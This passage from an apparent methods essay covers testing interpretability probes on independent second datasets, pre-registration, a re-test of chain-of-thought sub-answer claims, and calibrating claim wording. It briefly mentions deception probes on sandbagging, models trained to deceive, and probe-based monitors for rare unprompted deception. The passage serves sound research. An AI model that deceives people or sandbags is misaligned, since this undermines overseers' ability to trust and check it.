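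An audit like this needs a large test set. The filter left about 6,100 of the 46,435 test items for names, which is enough. At the same rate, only about five of 40 test pairs would remain.

### Passing the audit on one set only

XSTest does well on most of these checks. Alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, prompt length does not help tell the two apart, and Tsatsos tested every probe on unseen types of prompt. On four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. They beat that classifier on every held-out group of prompts for all four models. A researcher could reasonably have concluded that the probes detect harm rather than vocabulary.

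Tsatsos then applied the probes to OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors that contains 1,319 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 655 toxic ones. The probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text-only classifier scored 0.640. The probes' lead, previously 0.15 to 0.20, now ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless requests, but at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions on everyday topics. Tsatsos infers that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The OR-Bench labels come from automated moderation, so labelling errors may account for some of the decline, though they would affect the text-only classifier too.

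The threshold transferred even less well than the ranking. A threshold set to catch 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The checks on XSTest could not have predicted this, because they compare its prompts only with each other, and those prompts all follow the same 18 patterns. If a prompt sounds dangerous in a way that none of the patterns includes, XSTest scores can't show whether the probe would mistake it for harm.

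## How to run a replication before publication

Tsatsos showed that the XSTest probes were weak by testing them on OR-Bench in the same paper. Often another team has to re-test a finding later, but researchers can run this kind of test themselves before they publish. They need a second dataset that differs enough from the first and a plan that keeps them from adjusting the test until it succeeds.

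### How different the second dataset should be

A second dataset that isn't fully independent of the first is cheaper to make and can still reveal certain faults.

| Second dataset | What a lower score can expose | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| New items in the same templates | Memorised items, or a lucky test set | Any cue in the templates |
| New templates by the same author | Reliance on particular sentence frames | The author's vocabulary, habits and idea of the property |
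| A new author or generating model | One writer's or one model's style | Cues from shared instructions or examples |
| A new source and format | Reliance on layout, length, topic or genre | A poor definition of the property |
| Another team's dataset | The first team's definition and labelling rules | Cues that both teams overlooked |

A dataset is independent only if a new author creates it from different sources and instructions. New items or templates from the same author aren't enough. Independence can greatly affect the results. In tests by Bürger and colleagues, logistic regression did far worse on another team's role-play scenarios than on new topics.

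A sensible plan includes one dataset similar to the original, such as one with new sentence templates, and one very different dataset from a new source. Another team's dataset may not be the most different one, because that team may have reused the original format. A failure on it is also the hardest to explain, because so much has changed at once. If the probe works on new templates but fails on a new source, the likely causes are format, topic and labelling. If it already fails on new templates, the researcher can look for the cause in the sentence frames.

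### Writing the plan first

Pre-registration means recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the rule for judging the result before seeing the result. For a probe, the record should include:

- the claim, and the kinds of text it covers;
- the model, the layer, the tokens to average and any rescaling of the activations;
- the probe's weights and threshold;
- the score and the text-only baseline;
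- the marks for success and failure.

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretability claim should be open to disproof, and they rate probing only "maybe" on this standard. The claim "the model represents truth" is hard to disprove because its defenders can blame any failed transfer on the layer or the format. A test could disprove the narrower claim that "this direction at layer 14 ranks true statements above false ones, with or without a negation." Freezing the layer and the tokens matters because either choice can change a score substantially, as it did for the deception probes on sandbagging.

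A simple pass mark turns every weak or noisy result into a failure. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used a better rule to decide whether a model uses a number that its activations carry. The test replaces the part of the activation that carries the number with the matching part from another problem. It then counts how often the model's output changes to the one the new number predicts. Let $g$ be that share minus the share for a random replacement, with a confidence interval from $L$ to $U$. The verdict is

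$$\begin{cases} \text{used} & \text{if } g \geq 0.10 \text{ and } L > 0 \\ \text{not used} & \text{if } U < 0.02 \\ \text{unclear} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A further verdict, "unscorable", applies when the test fails on a case where the answer is known.

The same rule can be used for a transfer test, with $g$ as the probe's AUROC on the second dataset minus that of a text-only baseline. Both classifiers should be trained only on the first dataset, because a baseline trained on the second would have an unfair advantage. The plan also needs a minimum AUROC for the probe itself, perhaps 0.70. Otherwise, a probe at chance (0.50) could pass because the baseline had fallen to 0.30.

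Writing down the pass threshold also lets readers see when it changes. One of Shalev Merin's studies tested whether Ouro-1.4B, a small language model, computes an intermediate sum in word problems. The sum had to be easier to read than the best control by 0.15, and it failed with a margin of 0.118. For the next study, which used new problems, different controls and different scoring, Shalev Merin set the threshold at 0.025, and a margin of 0.075 passed. Because the paper states both thresholds, readers can see that the second result would have failed the first threshold.

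The record is more convincing if someone else can confirm its date. Before the run or the analysis, Shalev Merin committed every plan to a private repository and pushed all of them to GitHub except the plans for two accuracy checks. For five studies, however, the time of the first run could no longer be retrieved.

### Building the set and running the test

Whoever builds the second dataset should not see the probe's scores on it. A probe that guesses might get 50 of 100 items right. If the researcher then re-reads only the 50 errors and deletes 20 as ambiguous, accuracy rises to 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent, although each deletion may have been reasonable. The correct answers probably included about as many ambiguous items, which stayed in the dataset.

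The code still needs testing before the real run. Shalev Merin tested one analysis by replacing all the learned directions with random ones, which exposed a rounding error without revealing any result. Merin tested another on a small model with random weights. Replacing every activation in one problem with those from a second problem should reproduce the second problem's output exactly, and it did.

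The researcher then runs the tests in a fixed order, starting with a positive control, a case where the test ought to succeed. For a transfer test, the simplest control is to run held-out items from the original dataset through the new code. If the probe's score on those items has changed, the fault is in the code. The researcher next runs the transfer test with the frozen probe, and trains a new probe on the second dataset only after that. The order matters because retraining reveals which layer works best on the second dataset, and knowing this may tempt the researcher to revise the transfer test.

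The paper should report every dataset the team tried. If a worthless probe has a 10 per cent chance of passing on any one dataset, its chance of passing on at least one of five independent datasets is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41 per cent. A table in Shalev Merin's appendix lists the analyses, including the tests that failed, with the outcome of each and whether its rule was set before or after the data.

### When a model works out a sub-answer

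Shalev Merin also re-tested a published claim, and the re-test shows why the positive control should come first. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) studied problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The model wrote out its steps, called a chain of thought, before giving the answer. Kudo and colleagues wanted to know whether the model works out the sub-answer B while reading the problem or only while writing the steps.

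Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum, such as 2+3, appeared in both sets. They counted a value as computed once a probe's accuracy exceeded 90 per cent. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes reached 50.5 per cent for the sub-answer and 17.9 per cent for the answer before the steps began, and at least 97 per cent for both during the steps. All nine models showed the same pattern, and they concluded that models compute sub-answers only while writing the steps. Experiments in which they replaced activations supported this conclusion.

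The claim depends partly on a probe's failure, which is weak evidence that a value is absent. Shalev Merin found that a probe like theirs identified one of the numbers in the sub-answer's equation only 59 per cent of the time at the last token of the prompt. Comparing prompts that differed only in that number identified it perfectly, so the information was there and the 90 per cent rule would have missed it. (The probe did read the same number perfectly at the end of the equation itself.)

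Shalev Merin wrote new sets of problems in the same format for Qwen2.5-7B and first repeated the original analysis. Before the steps, the probe reached 64 per cent for the sub-answer and 32 per cent for the answer. Both figures are higher than the original ones but still far below 90 per cent.

The next test used pairs of problems that differed only in the operation, such as 3+2 and 3−2. If the model has computed the sub-answer, its activations should carry the sum in the first problem and the difference in the second. If the activations only mix the two numbers, a probe may be able to read both results in both problems. The test compared the probe's accuracy on the result each problem needed with its accuracy on the other result. Before the steps, the advantage for the needed result was 0.00 at one position and 0.03 at another, both below the pass mark of 0.05.

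That looked like support for Kudo and colleagues. Shalev Merin then ran the test one token before the model wrote the sub-answer, when the model must already have computed it (it wrote the right number 91 per cent of the time). The advantage was only 0.017. A test that can't detect a number the model is about to write gives no evidence that the number is absent earlier. The test seems to have failed because a probe at that position could read even arbitrary functions of the two numbers with an accuracy of at least 0.99, which left little room for the needed result to score higher.

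Shalev Merin replaced accuracy with the share of the remaining variation in the activations that each result explains. The new pass mark of 0.30 was based on 420 simulated datasets that contained mixtures of the numbers but no computed result, where the highest score was 0.19. The new test then had to pass controls that had played no part in its design. It scored 0.65 on a later step in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 on Mistral-7B, and none of 420 fresh simulations passed. Mistral replaced the planned model, which had solved 78 per cent of the problems when the plan required 80. Shalev Merin chose Mistral after seeing this result but did not change the test.

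On the problems from Kudo and colleagues, the new test returned "unclear" at both positions before the steps. It also returned "unclear" three tokens before the model wrote the sub-answer, so an "unclear" result does not show that the sub-answer is absent.

### Carrying a number forward

Two further studies replaced whole activations, which avoids having to find the right direction. In both, the model answered without writing any steps. The problems "a=1+b, b=3+2" and "a=2+b, b=3+1" both have the answer 6, but the sub-answer is 5 in the first and 4 in the second. Shalev Merin ran the first problem but replaced the activations at five tokens with those from the second. These were the tokens between the sub-answer's equation and the token just before the answer. If those tokens carry the sub-answer on its own, the model should now compute 1+4 and answer 5 instead of 6.

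This happened in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of pairs, so the conclusion was that the tokens do not carry the sub-answer. The positive control replaced the activations at the token of a number that differed between the two problems, and it produced the predicted answer in 88 to 90 per cent of pairs.

A reviewer of the draft pointed out that when both problems have the same answer, the test can't show whether the model has already worked out that answer and is carrying it forward. Shalev Merin therefore repeated the study with pairs whose answers differed. The model gave the other problem's answer in about 8 per cent of pairs. The plan required at least 10 per cent for a positive verdict and an interval entirely below 2 per cent for a negative one, so the result was "unclear". An unplanned analysis traced most of the effect to the equals sign just before the answer.

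Shalev Merin describes the results as consistent with the original claim for a sub-answer that the model carries on its own. That is fair, but the support is narrow. The clearest evidence comes from direct answers, whereas the original claim is mainly about written steps, where the tests could not show whether the model already held the sub-answer. The re-test covered one of the nine models and one of the five difficulty levels, with single-digit numbers. The last two studies used only problems that the model answered correctly. The problems also kept the original format, so a quirk of that format could affect both papers.

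### Which words the claim may keep

The wording of the paper's claim should also depend on the replication's results. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) ranks the verbs in interpretability papers by the evidence they require. "Is decodable from" and "predicts" require only a correlation, while "causally affects" and "mediates" require an intervention. "Encodes", "represents" and "computes" can suggest more than an average effect, for example that the researchers have found the mechanism the model relies on.

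The following guide combines their ranking with the possible results of a replication. A probe "passes" if it meets the criteria set in advance, including the margin over the text-only baseline.

| Result | Wording the claim may keep |
|---|---|
| No second dataset yet | "The label is decodable at layer 14 on this dataset" |
| The old probe passes on new templates only | "The label is decodable from sentences of this kind" |
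| The old probe passes on a new source and format | "One direction predicts the label on both datasets" |
| The old probe fails but a retrained one passes | "The label is decodable on each dataset", without mention of a shared direction |
| The old probe passes for some sub-types | The original wording, limited to those sub-types |
| The old probe responds equally to controls that lack the property | The name of the broader property |
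| Both probes fail and the positive control passes | The wording for a single dataset, with a report of the failure |
| The positive control fails, or the result lies between the marks | The wording for a single dataset, with the replication described as unclear |
| An intervention on the new data also changes the output | "This direction affects the model's answers on these prompts" |

None of these results justifies the unqualified claim that "the model represents truth." That claim would require evidence from many kinds of statements and evidence that the model uses the information.

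Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often papers use stronger language than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how strong each claim's wording and method were. Of the 185 claims with a valid rating, 53.5 per cent had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the method allows (95 per cent interval about 44 to 63). In 12.4 per cent, the gap was two levels, as when a paper uses only a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" something. Overstatement was about as common in the body of a paper as in its abstract.

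The figure depends heavily on how literally one reads the verbs. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from". The rating also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excluded claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase, the rate fell to 47.0 per cent. When the same model rated the claims again through an automated procedure, the rate was 41.9 per cent. Seven models all agreed on how strongly a claim was worded in only about a third of cases.

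Joshi and colleagues stress that the pilot does not show that the findings are wrong. Several groups had replicated the results of one of the papers with overstated language. Careful wording does not show that a finding is sound, either. The rating compares a claim with its method rather than with the range of its data, so "truth is decodable from layer 14" would count as well calibrated even if it held for only one set of city names.

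There seems to be no published estimate of how often interpretability findings replicate on independent data. Joshi and colleagues looked for replications of each claim but report no rate. Bai and colleagues counted failures, but these were mostly problems with running the code. In *Mechanist* (2026), AI systems reproduced 16 recent interpretability papers, but the scores measure how well the systems did the work rather than how many findings held up. Counting well-known re-tests wouldn't give an overall rate either, because researchers probably choose to re-test findings they already doubt.

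### What conferences ask for

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires a checklist with every submission and rejects papers without one before review. In the version Trott completed for a 2025 paper, one item is whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. Authors don't have to release their code, but they must provide "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". Because this item concerns reproduction, a paper could satisfy it fully with a result from a single dataset, even if that result is an artefact, as long as others can reproduce it.

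NeurIPS has made replications easier to publish. According to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is an official track of the 2026 conference and accepts confirmations, partial replications and failed replications. Each study must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The organisers strongly recommend sharing code but don't require it. The original paper must date from 2025 or later, so a re-test of the truth probes from 2022 and 2023 would not qualify.

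Failed replications must meet a higher standard in the main part of the conference. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines include a category for negative results, which must be surprising and rest on a deeper analysis than the observation that an experiment did not work. Levinstein and Herrmann's study of negation might meet that standard because it identified a cause. A report that only says a probe scored 0.55 on a second dataset probably would not. Such a report can go to the challenge, but only after the original paper has appeared. Authors who test their own probe before publication can include the result in the original paper.

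### Cost, exploration and rare behaviour

For many probes, computing takes up only a small part of the replication time, since the frozen probe only has to score a few hundred new texts. Human experts in the study by Bai and colleagues needed an average of 2.2 hours to evaluate a project, including re-running it and checking whether its findings held in new settings. *Mechanist* shows that AI systems can now do much of this work. Writing and labelling an independent dataset takes longer, but researchers can often use one that another team has already published. Researchers who don't have time even for that can still publish with the wording for a single dataset.

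Strict plans suit confirmation better than discovery, and much of interpretability is still exploratory, so they are less useful in the early stages. Shalev Merin used unplanned analysis to find out why the first test had failed, and no plan could have specified its replacement in advance. But the replacement then had to pass fresh controls, and a plan is useful at that stage. A plan also needn't prevent changes. In one study, the frozen code required 90 per cent accuracy where the plan specified 50, and Shalev Merin corrected the mismatch after the first run and reported the correction. Joshi and colleagues accept that evidence without a guarantee of generalising may be enough for exploration, but not for systems where safety depends on the result.

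Replication is harder when the behaviour is rare. Ten real examples of a model deceiving someone unprompted, for instance, are too few to build two large datasets. Researchers can train the probe on artificial examples and keep all the real ones for the test, as *CG-Probes* did. The result will still be imprecise, since ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy of 0.69. Researchers can add examples from models trained to deceive, but only after checking that those models believe something other than what they say. When none of this is possible, the verdict is "unclear", and a monitor based on the probe needs other safeguards.

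The second dataset may also have flaws. These are more likely to make a good probe fail than to make a bad one pass, because a bad probe passes only if both datasets contain the artefact it relies on. If the replication fails, researchers should therefore check the new data before withdrawing the claim. A successful replication is more trustworthy than a failed one, unless the two datasets have an obvious common origin.
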